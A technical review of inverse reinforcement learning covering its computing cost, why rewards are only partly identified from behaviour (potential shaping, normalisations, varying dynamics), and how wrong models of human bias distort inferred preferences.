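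Wu and colleagues point out that adding recordings doesn't solve the tree problem, because the learner may still try every other path before concluding that none of them is worthwhile. They solve it with pessimism, assuming that actions unlike those in the data have low value. Algorithms for offline reinforcement learning, which learn from fixed recordings, already do this to avoid overrating such actions. Wu and colleagues put four of these algorithms in the inner loop. The learner still acts in the environment between updates, so it can learn to recover from its own mistakes.

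The table gives the average number of iterations each version needed to reach 90% of the expert's performance and stay there for five iterations. The ordinary inner loop also had the expert's recordings. CQL, IQL, AWAC and LB-SAC are the four offline algorithms.

| Robot | Ordinary inner loop | CQL | IQL | AWAC | LB-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 148 | 99 | 78 | 141 | 25 |
| HalfCheetah | 92 | 48 | 180 | 12 | 150 |
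| Walker2d | 597 | 107 | 6 | 22 | 34 |
| Ant | 113 | 52 | 16 | 16 | 26 |

Pessimism helped in 14 of the 16 cases, once by a factor of 100, but two of the algorithms made HalfCheetah slower. Each average comes from only three or four runs, and the gain for AWAC on Hopper is well within the noise. Some iterations also take longer than others. LB-SAC, for instance, trains several value functions at once, so its real saving is probably smaller than the one shown in the table.

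Both follow-ups still need an environment in which the learner can act. Pessimism also relies on the learner being able to do what the expert does. If a robot arm can't move like the human hand it is imitating, it may have to reach the same goal by another path, which pessimism would discourage. Wu and colleagues had not tested their method on real robots.

### Sharing the work among many agents

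A transport authority may want to know the preferences of thousands of commuters who use the same network. Inferring each person's reward separately multiplies the computation by the number of people. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that avoids most of this repetition.

The method assumes that everyone's behaviour is a mixture of a few shared patterns. One pattern might be the choices of someone who cares only about speed, and another those of someone who avoids crowds. Formally, each agent $i$ has a score for every action in every state, and a softmax turns the scores into choice probabilities. The score is a weighted sum of $k$ shared components:

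$$\Theta_i(s,a) = \sum_{j=1}^{k} W_{ij}\,\phi_j(s,a)$$

The algorithm first fits the components $\phi_j$ and the weights $W_{ij}$ to everybody's recordings together. It then converts behaviour into rewards using the conversion step from GenPQR, a 2025 method that needs only classification and regression and never searches for a best policy. This conversion is linear. If $L$ stands for it, and the average reward across actions is zero in every state, then

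$$r_i(s,a) \approx \sum_{j=1}^{k} W_{ij}\,(L\phi_j)(s,a)$$

The computationally intensive step therefore runs once per component instead of once per agent. With 128 agents and four components, the number of conversions falls from 128 to four.

The exact conversion starts from the logarithms of the choice probabilities, which are the scores minus a correction that makes the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The approximate formula leaves out this correction because it isn't a weighted sum of shared components, so including it would require a separate conversion for every agent. Leaving it out can distort the rewards when actions affect which state comes next. Tran and colleagues compared the two versions in 12 settings. Each version recovered rewards better in five, and there was no clear difference in the other two. These comparisons used only five or eight agents, and the paper's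 theoretical guarantees cover the exact version but not the faster, approximate one.

The method's running time grew roughly as $N^{0.21}$, where $N$ is the number of agents. Going from 8 agents to 128 increased it by only about 80%, while the time for fitting each agent separately grew about 16-fold. With 128 agents, the method was faster than running GenPQR for each agent by a factor of about 13 on a simulated driving task, 6 on a navigation task and 4 on a simulated recommender system. These gains are smaller than the 32-fold drop in conversions, presumably because the algorithm still has to fit the policies to every agent's data.

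Accuracy also improved. In states an agent had never visited, the correlation between inferred and true rewards was 0.88 on the driving task, compared with 0.74 for separate fitting. On the recommender, it was 0.78, compared with 0.18 for separate fitting.

In exchange, the agents have to share structure, and their recordings have to reveal it. The people who visit each state must be varied enough to show the effect of every component there, though not everyone needs to visit every state. If only people in a hurry use a station, their choices can't show what someone who hates crowds would do there. Tran and colleagues tested this by deleting observations from the agents who revealed most about one component in selected states. The error grew mainly along that component, and more than when they deleted the same number of observations from other agents.

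They also built the shared structure into their tests by giving every agent a reward that combined the same four features. Using too few components made the results gradually worse, while using too many did little harm. The method hasn't been tested on real behaviour, and it saves time only on inferring the rewards. To predict what each commuter would do if a train line closed, the authority would still have to solve a planning problem for each of them, because the best policy for a mixture of rewards can't be found by mixing the best policies for the individual rewards.

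### Has the cost gone, or moved?

Newer algorithms have removed part of the computing cost. The methods of Chen and colleagues and Tran and colleagues recover rewards without searching for a new policy after every guess, so IRL no longer requires repeated planning. Repeated planning also wasn't prohibitive on the tasks that researchers use for comparison. The slowest run that Chen and colleagues report took less than 19 hours. Evidence that computing cost stops people from using IRL would have to come from much larger problems, and none of these papers tested the new methods at the scale of a national road network.

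The separate gains don't multiply into one large speed-up because the researchers measured different things. Swamy and colleagues counted interactions, Wu and Choudhury counted iterations, and Chen and colleagues measured hours for a fixed number of steps. Tran and colleagues' method saves nothing when there is only one agent.

Much of the remaining work is now in simulation and data collection. Restarts, expert bootstrapping and pessimism all require an environment where the learner can practise. For a simulated robot, this mostly takes computing time. For a patient's treatment or a household's finances, somebody would first have to work out the effects of each action, and faster chips don't provide that knowledge. The loop-free and shared methods can work from recordings alone, but only if those recordings cover the right states and actions.

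Both methods also depend on a choice that the demonstrations can't settle. Chen and colleagues have to pick an amount to add to the values in each state, and when they skipped this step, their results got worse on every task they report. Tran and colleagues assume they know the average reward across actions in each state, and adjusted the true rewards in their tests to fit that assumption. Slower algorithms face the same ambiguity and also settle it with assumptions, such as a reward that depends on only a few features.

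## Could the reward be recovered if behaviour were known exactly?

Suppose a researcher knows the exact probability of every turn a driver makes at every junction, and has the road map and unlimited computing power. Suppose also that the driver follows the maximum-entropy model perfectly. The driver's reward would still be only partially identified, because more than one reward would produce the same behaviour.

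### Two rewards, one behaviour

At junction A, a driver can turn left to reach a place called L or right to reach a place called R, and then the trip ends. There is no discounting, and $\sigma$ is 1. The driver might have either of these rewards:

- The destination reward gives the driver 1 for being at L and nothing for anything else.
- The turning reward gives the driver 1 for the act of turning left, wherever it leads.

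Under both rewards, turning left is worth 1 in total and turning right is worth 0, so the softmax gives the same probability of turning left, $e/(e+1)$, or about 73%. Recording more trips would make the estimate of this probability more precise, but it wouldn't show which reward is correct.

Suppose roadworks swap the destinations, so that left leads to R and right leads to L. A driver with the destination reward will turn left 27% of the time, while a driver with the turning reward will still turn left 73% of the time. A planner who had settled on the wrong reward would predict 73% left turns when the true share was 27%, or the reverse.

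### The general form of the ambiguity

The same thing can be done to any reward in any MDP. Choose a function $h$ that gives each state a number, and change the reward to

$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s') - h(s)$$

It is as if the driver received a voucher worth $h$ on reaching each state and handed it back on leaving. Over a whole trip the vouchers cancel, except for the one at the starting state, which the driver can't influence.

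To check that the policy stays the same, suppose that the new values are the old ones minus $h(s)$, and put them into the two equations that define $Q$ and $V$:

$$r'(s,a) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a)\,[V(s') - h(s')] = Q(s,a) - h(s)$$

$$\sigma \log \sum_a \exp\{[Q(s,a) - h(s)]/\sigma\} = V(s) - h(s)$$

Both equations hold. Every action in a state has lost the same amount, $h(s)$, and the softmax depends only on differences between actions, so the action probabilities stay the same.

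In the example, setting $h$ to 1 at L and 0 everywhere else turns the destination reward into the turning reward. The reward for turning left rises by 1 because the turn leads to L, and the reward for being at L falls by 1. But the formula depends on the dynamics, so these changes cancel only on the old map. After the swap, the turning reward still rewards the driver for turning left, although that turn no longer leads to L.

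Machine learning researchers call this change potential shaping. Economists had already shown that it is essentially the only ambiguity in the model, a proof that *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits to Magnac and Thesmar in 2002. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, gave a version for machine learning and a simple count that explains it. A reward has $|S||A|$ numbers, one for each action in each state. A policy's action probabilities must add up to 1 in each state, so it has only $|S|(|A|-1)$ independent numbers. That leaves $|S|$ of the reward's numbers free, one per state. On a map with 300,000 states, perfect knowledge of behaviour would leave 300,000 numbers undetermined, unless the researcher restricted the form of the reward.

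### A reward that fits any policy

One member of this family needs no inference at all:

$$r(s,a) = \sigma \log \pi(a\mid s)$$

With this reward, every state has value zero, because the probabilities add up to 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0. So $Q$ equals $r$, and the softmax of $Q$ gives back $\pi$. For the driver at A, the reward is −0.31 for turning left and −1.31 for turning right.

This works for any policy that gives every action some chance, even if a driver picks turns by rolling dice. A perfect fit is therefore not evidence that an unrestricted reward is right.

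In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, Van der Laan, Kallus and Bibaut (2025) ran a simulation in which they knew the true reward. They derived five reward estimates from one estimated policy, so all five fit held-out behaviour identically. Their correlations with the true reward ranged from −0.01 to 0.72.

### Adding a normalisation

To choose one reward from the family, the researcher has to add an assumption from outside the data, called a normalisation. Van der Laan and colleagues use normalisations of the form

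$$\sum_a \nu(a\mid s)\,r(s,a) = g(s)$$

where $\nu$ is a reference policy that the researcher chooses and $g(s)$ is the average reward that this policy would earn in state $s$. This gives one condition per state, which matches the number of free values.

If $\nu$ always takes the same action, the researcher needs to know only the reward for that action, called the anchor. Economists often use doing nothing as the anchor and set its reward to zero. If $\nu$ chooses evenly among all actions and $g$ is zero, the rewards in each state must average to zero.

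These choices affect which reward is selected. Setting $g$ to zero everywhere implies that no state is better than another in itself, at least under the reference policy. At L, the driver can only finish the trip, so this normalisation sets the reward there to zero. It will therefore select the turning reward even if the driver cares about reaching L.

### How GenPQR works

GenPQR, short for Generalized Policy-to-Q-to-Reward, starts from the logarithm of the policy, which already fits, and finds the shaping that makes it satisfy the normalisation. With $\sigma = 1$, it has three steps:

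1. Estimate the policy $\pi$ from the recordings with a classifier, a program that predicts the action from the state.

2. Solve one linear Bellman equation for a function $q$:

$$q(s,a) = \log \pi(a\mid s) - g(s) + \beta \sum_{s'} p(s'\mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \nu(a'\mid s')\,q(s',a')$$

3. Calculate the reward from $q$:

$$r(s,a) = q(s,a) - \sum_b \nu(b\mid s)\,q(s,b) + g(s)$$

In the second step, $q$ is the total reward an agent would collect by taking action $a$ and then following the reference policy, if the reward at each step were $\log \pi - g$. The reference policy is fixed in advance, so the equation contains no maximum or softmax, and the algorithm only has to evaluate that policy once.

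The third step gives a reward that meets both requirements. Averaging it over the reference policy cancels the two $q$ terms and leaves $g(s)$, as the normalisation requires. Substituting the equation for $q$ gives the logarithm of the policy plus a shaping term in which $h(s) = \sum_a \nu(a\mid s)\,q(s,a)$, so the reward also fits the behaviour exactly.

The algorithm solves the linear equation by regression. It starts with $q = 0$ and computes the right-hand side for every recorded step, using the recorded next state. It then trains a regression model to predict these values from the state and action, and repeats the process with the new $q$. The neural network version in the experiments used eight rounds. Because the method uses recorded next states, it needs neither a known model of the dynamics nor a simulator.

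The driver at A shows how much the recovered reward depends on the normalisation. Suppose turning right at A is the anchor, with a reward of zero, and being at R is also worth zero. The table gives the results for two assumptions about L, with the driver turning left 73% of the time in both cases.

| | Assume being at L is worth 1 | Assume being at L is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|
| $q$ at L | −1 | 0 |
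| $q$ for turning left | −1.31 | −0.31 |
| $q$ for turning right | −1.31 | −1.31 |
| Inferred reward for turning left | 0 | 1 |
| Predicted left turns after the swap | 27% | 73% |

### Guarantees and experiments

Van der Laan and colleagues proved a bound on the error in the inferred reward, compared with the true reward that satisfies the same normalisation. For typical classifiers and regression models, and ignoring logarithmic factors, the error is at most of the order of

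$$\frac{\sqrt{C_{\nu/\pi}\,C_{\text{cov}}}}{1-\beta}\left(\varepsilon + \sqrt{\frac{d_q}{n}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{p_{\min}}}\sqrt{\frac{d_\pi}{n}}\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of recorded steps, and $d_q$ and $d_\pi$ measure the complexity of the regression model and the classifier. The term $\varepsilon$ is the error that remains because the regression model can't represent the solution exactly. Quadrupling the data halves the other two terms but doesn't reduce $\varepsilon$.

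The constants in the bound show where the method will work poorly. $C_{\nu/\pi}$ is the largest ratio of the reference policy's probability of an action to the agent's. If the agent takes the anchor action only 1% of the time in some state, this ratio is at least 100. The same ratio is a factor in $C_{\text{cov}}$, which measures how well the recordings cover the states that the reference policy would visit, so the bound can grow a hundredfold. The smallest probability of any action, $p_{\min}$, also matters, because an agent who almost never makes a bad choice reveals little about how bad it would be.

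Van der Laan and colleagues ran each experiment 100 times in a simulated environment with five continuous state variables. They compared GenPQR with DeepPQR, a 2020 method that also needs an anchor action but learns part of the solution only from steps where the agent took that action. With 200 recordings and a rare anchor, GenPQR's mean squared error was 0.91, compared with 2.60 for DeepPQR. With 2,500 recordings and a common anchor, the errors were closer, at 0.60 for GenPQR and 0.70 for DeepPQR. The difference was greatest when the agent had many actions to choose from. At 40 actions, DeepPQR's error exceeded 4, while GenPQR's stayed below 0.5.

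In another test, with 1,000 recordings, GenPQR took about half as long as a neural maximum-entropy method and a fifth as long as adversarial IRL. Its rewards correlated at 0.81 with the true ones, compared with 0.35 for the maximum-entropy method. But the true rewards were designed to satisfy GenPQR's normalisation, so GenPQR had correct information that the maximum-entropy method didn't use.

Good coverage remains essential. Tran and colleagues tested GenPQR on simulated users of a recommender system, then changed the system so that it suppressed each user's favourite genre. For every extra 10% of time that users spent in previously unrecorded states, the policies based on GenPQR's rewards performed 17.6 percentage points worse. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) addresses the related problem that errors in an inferred reward carry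 over to planning in a new environment. Its method solves the equations for the old and new environments together, which removes the leading effect of errors in solving the old one. Experiments on a simulator of sepsis treatment supported the analysis.

Once the researcher supplies a normalisation, GenPQR removes the inner loop, although the regressions can still require a lot of computation when there are many states. More computation can't supply $g$, however. Comparing policies under the old dynamics is possible without $g$, but predicting behaviour under new dynamics requires it or some substitute. The method also can't detect when people depart from the maximum-entropy model, because it will find a reward for any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability.

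### Known rewards and measured outcomes

An anchor action is most plausible when one option leaves the agent with a known result. A shopper who leaves without buying anything has spent nothing and gained nothing, so a reward of zero may be close enough. A driver has no comparable option, because every turn takes time and fuel. In medicine, giving no treatment is a recognisable action, but its reward depends on how ill the patient is. Setting that reward to zero in every state would assume that an untreated patient with sepsis is as well off as one with a cold. A good anchor therefore needs a known reward in every state, and the agent must choose it often enough to provide data.

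Measurements can sometimes replace the assumption. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) points out that $g$ could come from a separate dataset of observed rewards. Van der Laan and colleagues tested this with two datasets from the same simulated population. One recorded only states and actions, and the other recorded only states and outcomes. They used the population's behaviour as the reference policy, so the average outcome in each state gave them $g$.

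With 100 recordings of outcomes, this did no better than using an anchor whose reward was known exactly. With 5,000, it cut the error from 0.443 to 0.210. A hospital might have such data for standard care, but the outcomes have to measure what the agent values. Survival records wouldn't give the right $g$ for a doctor who is also trying to spare patients pain.

Another option is to restrict the form of the reward. If the researcher knows that the driver at A cares only about places, they can rule out the turning reward. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied a standard economic model of a firm deciding how much to invest. Even with data from two different environments, they couldn't recover an unrestricted reward. When they assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of output, existing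 capital and new investment, they recovered all three weights exactly. This is useful if economic theory justifies those three features. If the firm also values something else, such as avoiding layoffs, the method will wrongly attribute the effects of that preference to the three features.

### Watching the same agent under different dynamics

The swap at junction A suggests that we could recover the reward without such an assumption by watching the driver after the roadworks begin. If left turns fall to 27%, the driver wants to reach L, and if they stay at 73%, the driver likes turning left.

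Cao and colleagues proved that this works in general when the dynamics differ enough. Any reward that fits the behaviour in one environment can be written in terms of the policy and the unknown values $V$. If the agent has the same reward in two environments, the two expressions must be equal for every state and action:

$$\sigma\log\pi_1(a\mid s) + V_1(s) - \beta_1 \sum_{s'} p_1(s'\mid s,a)V_1(s') = \sigma\log\pi_2(a\mid s) + V_2(s) - \beta_2 \sum_{s'} p_2(s'\mid s,a)V_2(s')$$

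The subscripts refer to the two environments. There are $|S||A|$ equations and only $2|S|$ unknowns, the values in each environment. If enough of the equations are independent, they determine the reward up to a single constant added everywhere, which does not affect choices in a process that never ends. The equations are linear, so once the policies are known, solving them requires no search for a best policy.

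Rolland and colleagues turned this into a test that a researcher can run before looking at the behaviour. Write $P^1_a$ and $P^2_a$ for the tables of probabilities of moving between states under action $a$ in each environment, and $I$ for the identity matrix. The reward is recoverable up to a constant exactly when

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\beta_1P^1_{a_1} & I-\beta_2P^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\beta_1P^1_{a_{|A|}} & I-\beta_2P^2_{a_{|A|}}\end{pmatrix} = 2|S|-1$$

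The rank is the number of independent constraints in the equations. On a simulated grid of 100 squares, raising the chance of a random move from 20% to 40% was enough to pass the rank test. Changing only how much the agent discounted the future was also enough.

Rolland and colleagues proved that the reward can't be fully recovered, however many environments one observes, if part of the state changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. For example, a commuter who hates rain and one who doesn't mind it may take exactly the same roads, because their choice of road doesn't affect the weather.

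Predicting behaviour accurately doesn't always require recovering the full reward. The commuter's feelings about rain won't affect route choices in another city either, though they might affect a decision about where to live. Rolland and colleagues give a second rank test for whether data from the observed environments are enough to predict behaviour in a particular new one. On a grid with random wind, data from four wind patterns were enough to predict behaviour under any other pattern, although the reward remained ambiguous.

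### When the data are limited

These results assume exact knowledge of the policies. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows how much this matters with an example that has two states and two actions. The agent is rewarded for being in one of the states. In the first environment, the actions have no effect on where the agent goes next, and in the second, one action in one state has a tiny effect. The two environments together pass the rank test, but a reward with the opposite sign, which penalises being in that state, explains the behaviour almost equally well. This is because the actions barely matter in either environment, so the agent acts almost at random under either reward. Using the reversed reward in an environment where actions had large effects would produce the wrong behaviour.

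The test gives a yes or no answer, whereas a researcher with limited data needs to know how different the environments are. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this with an angle $\theta$ between the two sets of shaping terms that the environments allow. If the inferred reward explains the behaviour in both environments to within an error $\hat\varepsilon$, the loss from using it under any other dynamics is at most proportional to

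$$\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\sin^2(\theta/2)}$$

When the angle is small, halving it makes this bound about four times larger. The bound's constant factor can also be enormous. For the maximum-entropy model with five actions and a discount factor of 0.9, one part of it is $5^{12}$, about 244 million. This is a worst-case guarantee, and the method may do much better in practice. The experiment on a small windy grid used between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations. The inferred rewards transferred better when the two winds made the environments more different.

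A reward learned in one environment can still be useful if the dynamics change only slightly. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also proved a bound on the loss in this case, which depends on how far the new dynamics are from the old ones. A transport authority might therefore trust an inferred reward after a small change in traffic speeds, but have less reason to trust it after closing a bridge.

### Choosing what to vary

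A researcher who can control the environment can choose the most informative changes. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) showed that a learner free to impose any dynamics could use a logarithmic number of experiments to recover the reward as fully as theory allows. Most researchers can choose only from the environments they are able to create.

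*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for making that choice. The method estimates which parts of the reward are still uncertain, then collects the next demonstration in the environment where those parts would affect behaviour most. The reward is assumed to be a weighted sum of known features. After an initial period of trying every environment in turn, the upper bound on the loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. In other environments, there may also be a bias that no number of demonstrations will remove, because none of the available environments reveals the relevant part of the reward.

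The method was tested on 100 random mazes with simulated experts. A simpler method that took the mazes in turn needed 100 demonstrations to do as well as this one did with 20 when run without the initial period. The better method often chose mazes whose goals were unreachable. The expert wandered at random in those mazes, which showed that no square it could reach was better than another.

This reduces the number of demonstrations needed, but it brings back some of the computation. Each time the method updates the reward, it has to find a best policy for every environment it uses. Villin and colleagues say this takes a lot of computation with many environments, and suggest training one policy that adapts to all of them. They tested only small problems and left larger ones for later work.

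### Where different dynamics are available

Robotics laboratories are well suited to this approach. Villin and colleagues point out that a laboratory can easily change an object's weight, friction or starting position, while each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. A driving simulator can also vary the road conditions. In both cases, the same person can demonstrate the task under each set of dynamics, so it is reasonable to assume the reward stays the same.

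Outside the laboratory, researchers usually have to wait for something to change. Rolland and colleagues suggest finance, where conditions change constantly and one investor may adapt to many of the changes. A transport authority could use a bridge closure in the same way. But people must know about the change and have time to adjust, and their preferences must stay the same. If drivers keep taking the old route for a week because they haven't heard about the closure, the inferred reward will wrongly include a preference for that route. Comparing drivers in two cities would be riskier, because their preferences may differ.

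Sometimes there has been no suitable change, as with Denmark's car tax. Researchers also cannot alter a patient's illness or a family's finances just to see how the patient or family responds. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expect that nobody will fully eliminate the ambiguity in practice, except possibly in very narrow domains. A laboratory task with adjustable dynamics may be one such domain, but a person's values as a whole are not.

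## What happens when the assumed model of the person is wrong?

The results so far assume that people follow a known behavioural model, usually the maximum-entropy model. Real people misjudge risks, give in to temptation and underestimate how long things take. Skalse and Abate point out that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science, so any practical model will be partly wrong. Researchers call this mismatch misspecification. An obvious remedy is to infer both the model and the reward from behaviour.

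### One policy, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone can't determine both what a person wants and how they pursue it. They describe a person as a planner–reward pair, $(p, R)$. The reward $R$ is what the person wants. The planner $p$ is the procedure that turns any reward into a policy, and it contains all the person's skills and biases. A pair is compatible with a policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

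Suppose an observer knows exactly what a driver will do in every situation, and the driver always takes the fastest route. At least four pairs are compatible with this:

- The driver wants to arrive early and plans perfectly.
- The driver wants to arrive late and plans perfectly badly, always choosing the worst action for that purpose.
- The driver wants nothing, and takes the fastest route regardless.
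- The driver enjoys each turn on the fastest route for its own sake, and never looks beyond the next turn.

Any other policy splits in the same ways. There is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces $\pi$ whatever the person wants, so every possible reward belongs to some compatible pair. To get the perfectly bad planner, let $-p$ be the planner that treats each reward as $p$ would treat its negative. Then

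$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi$$

and negating both parts leaves the behaviour unchanged.

Observing the driver under different dynamics can resolve the shaping ambiguity, but it doesn't help here. If a road closes, the driver who wants to be late and gets everything wrong will switch to the new fastest route, just like the driver who wants to be early. So whatever policy a machine follows on the driver's behalf, there is a reward compatible with the driver's behavior under which it loses at least half as much value as the worst policy could lose under any reward.

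### Preferring the simplest explanation

Scientists often choose between explanations that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. They argue that this doesn't single out the true pair:

1. Any compatible pair yields the policy with one short extra instruction, which is to run the planner on the reward. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
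2. Another short instruction turns the policy into a pair with no real content, such as "ignore the reward and do this". Such pairs are therefore about as simple as a compatible pair can be.
3. The instruction "negate both parts" turns the true pair into its opposite, so those two are about equally simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the true pair is more complex than the empty ones, because it has to specify how strongly each bias affects each decision. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The claim about complexity is a conjecture, which they support with evidence that people disagree about what counts as rational and with the long failure to find a simple theory of human rationality. Their main conclusion doesn't depend on this conjecture,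 because even if the true pair were as simple as any other, its opposite would be about as simple.

The argument depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair is the single character 0 and every other pair takes millions of characters. The proofs exclude this by assuming a "reasonable" language, in which basic operations like negation are short to write. That seems fair, because anyone who designed the other language would already need to know the true pair.

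A better objection is that "about equally simple" allows a gap of some fixed size. If each extra bit of program halves an explanation's probability, a gap of ten bits favours one pair over another by about 1,000 to one. But which pair it favoured would depend on details of the programming language, not on anything the person did. Other measures of simplicity don't help much either. Judging only the reward's simplicity favours the driver who wants nothing, and judging only the planner's favours the one who never looks past the next turn. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't single out the true pair either.

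### How much needs to be assumed?

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the problem is hopeless. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and their judgements often agree. So people must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from behaviour alone, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. One candidate is that people are usually fairly good at getting what they want, which rules out the explanation that the driver is trying to be late.

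Knowing how someone reached a decision could also help, because different calculations can lead to the same action. In the paper's example, Alice calls Bob's bet in poker. She might want the money and have estimated from the cards that she would probably win, or she might want to flatter Bob and have judged from his confidence that she would probably lose. But to read such a calculation from a brain, a researcher would have to know what each quantity in it stands for, which requires further assumptions.

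Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether modest assumptions are enough. They trained a neural network to act as the planner and learn a demonstrator's biases from data. The demonstrators were 12 simulated travellers on random 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried a reward or penalty. Six of them were an optimal traveller, a short-sighted one, an overconfident one, an underconfident one, one who gave in to nearby temptations and one who took long detours to avoid them. The other six were noisy versions of these.

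One method learned the planner from 7,000 tasks with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in 1,000 others. The second method, which had no known rewards, started with a network trained to imitate an optimal planner, then adjusted the planner and the rewards together to fit 8,000 demonstrations. The table shows the share of the maximum true reward that a perfect planner would collect using the inferred reward.

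| Method | Average, all 12 travellers | Optimal traveller only |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the traveller is optimal | 67.0% | 87.3% |
| Assume Boltzmann rationality | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| Learn the planner from known rewards | 89.5% | 86.9% |
| Learn both, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% | 88.5% |
| Learn both, without that start | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Assume the traveller is optimal, with an exact planner | 71.9% | 98.1% |

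Starting from an optimal planner raised the score from 2.6% to 86.4%. This supports the view that a modest assumption can be enough when it is roughly true, as it was for most of these travellers. The version without that start also illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. For the optimal traveller, it predicted 72.4% of actions in new mazes, more than any other method, but the rewards it inferred were almost useless.

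Both learning methods also assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption because people may have different habits for different tasks.

Shah and colleagues conclude that the neural network's planning errors lowered the score by more than learning the biases raised it. This is true for the optimal traveller, where an exact planner scored 98.1% and the learned ones scored 87% to 89%. Averaged over all 12 travellers, however, the exact planner scored only 71.9%, because it wrongly assumed that everyone was optimal. Noise caused most of its failures. It scored 96% to 99% with four of the five travellers who had a consistent bias and no noise, but 8.7% with the traveller who was noisy and otherwise unbiased. Shah and colleagues suggest that consistent biases did little harm because a traveller who eventually reaches the best square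 still reveals where it is. These biases could do more harm in tasks where what happens along the way matters more.

### Choosing the wrong bias

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compared a wider range of biases, including loss aversion, optimism, short-sightedness and the illusion of control (overestimating one's influence over random events). They simulated people because nobody can check an inferred reward against a real person's true reward. Asking people what they want would only replace one assumption with another, about how their answers relate to their preferences.

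The main test used 20 random MDPs with 10 states, two actions and 64 possible rewards. The observer first treated all 64 rewards as equally likely, then updated these probabilities after watching up to 30 steps of behaviour. If the person had a systematic bias and the observer assumed Boltzmann rationality, the result could be worse than if the observer had ignored the behaviour.

In a grid example, a person is close to a small reward and further from a larger one. They can plan only four steps ahead, so they go to the nearby reward without considering the other. An observer who assumes they considered both will conclude that the nearby reward is worth almost as much as the distant one, or more.

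An inexact model of the bias still helped. In many cases, assuming the right type of bias but the wrong strength worked much better than assuming Boltzmann rationality. Mistaking one of two kinds of short-sightedness for the other (discounting the future heavily, or ignoring everything after a fixed number of steps) also worked better than assuming none.

Biased behaviour can even be more informative than rational behaviour if the observer models it correctly. In a driving simulation, a car had to merge into a lane with two slower cars, and the observer had to work out which of four weights the driver placed on speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between the cars whatever their weight, so the observer typically still gave the correct weight a probability of 25%, no better than a guess. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough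 about speed, which raised the typical probability to about 50%. But the observer knew exactly how far ahead each driver planned, which is rarely possible with real people.

### Which errors can the standard models tolerate?

Simulations can test only a few kinds of error. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked which errors each standard model can tolerate in general. Let $f$ be the behavioural model that the researcher assumes, and $g$ the one that the person really follows. If the person's true reward is $R^*$, the observed policy is $g(R^*)$. Given unlimited data, the algorithm settles on some reward $R_H$ that explains this policy under the assumed model:

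$$f(R_H) = g(R^*)$$

The model $f$ is robust to misspecification with $g$ if every such $R_H$ is equivalent to $R^*$. The definition also requires that $f$ and $g$ differ, that $f$ give an equivalent reward when it is the correct model, and that the person never behave in a way that $f$ rules out.

Skalse and Abate use two standards for whether two rewards are equivalent. The weaker requires them to have the same best policies. The stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order, which matters if a machine can't find the best policy and has to choose among imperfect ones.

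| Assumed model | Errors it tolerates if only the best policies must match | Errors it tolerates if the whole ranking must match |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None, and it fails even when the model is correct |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, as long as every action has some chance and the best actions are the most likely | Only a wrong level of randomness |
| Maximum entropy | Some, but the condition has no simple description | Only a wrong level of randomness |

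Boltzmann rationality does best under the weaker standard, but it can still mislead researchers when people follow the maximum-entropy model. In Ziebart and colleagues' example, two of the three routes share their first turn. If those two are slightly worse than the third, with values of −3.2 each against −3, the maximum-entropy model with $\sigma = 1$ still sends 62% of drivers to the shared turn. A researcher who assumes Boltzmann rationality will wrongly conclude that the shared turn leads to the best route.

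None of the three models tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong dynamics, even under the weaker standard. The vouchers that illustrated the shaping ambiguity show why, because they cancel only at the right discount factor. If the researcher assumes $\beta_{\text{assumed}}$ and the driver uses $\beta_{\text{true}}$, reaching a place with a voucher worth $h$ brings a net gain of

$$(\beta_{\text{assumed}} - \beta_{\text{true}})\,h$$

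With discount factors of 0.95 and 0.94, a voucher worth 1,000 leaves a gain of 10. The researcher's algorithm can't rule out such a voucher, so a large enough $h$ can change which action looks best, however small the error in the discount factor. Yet researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily.

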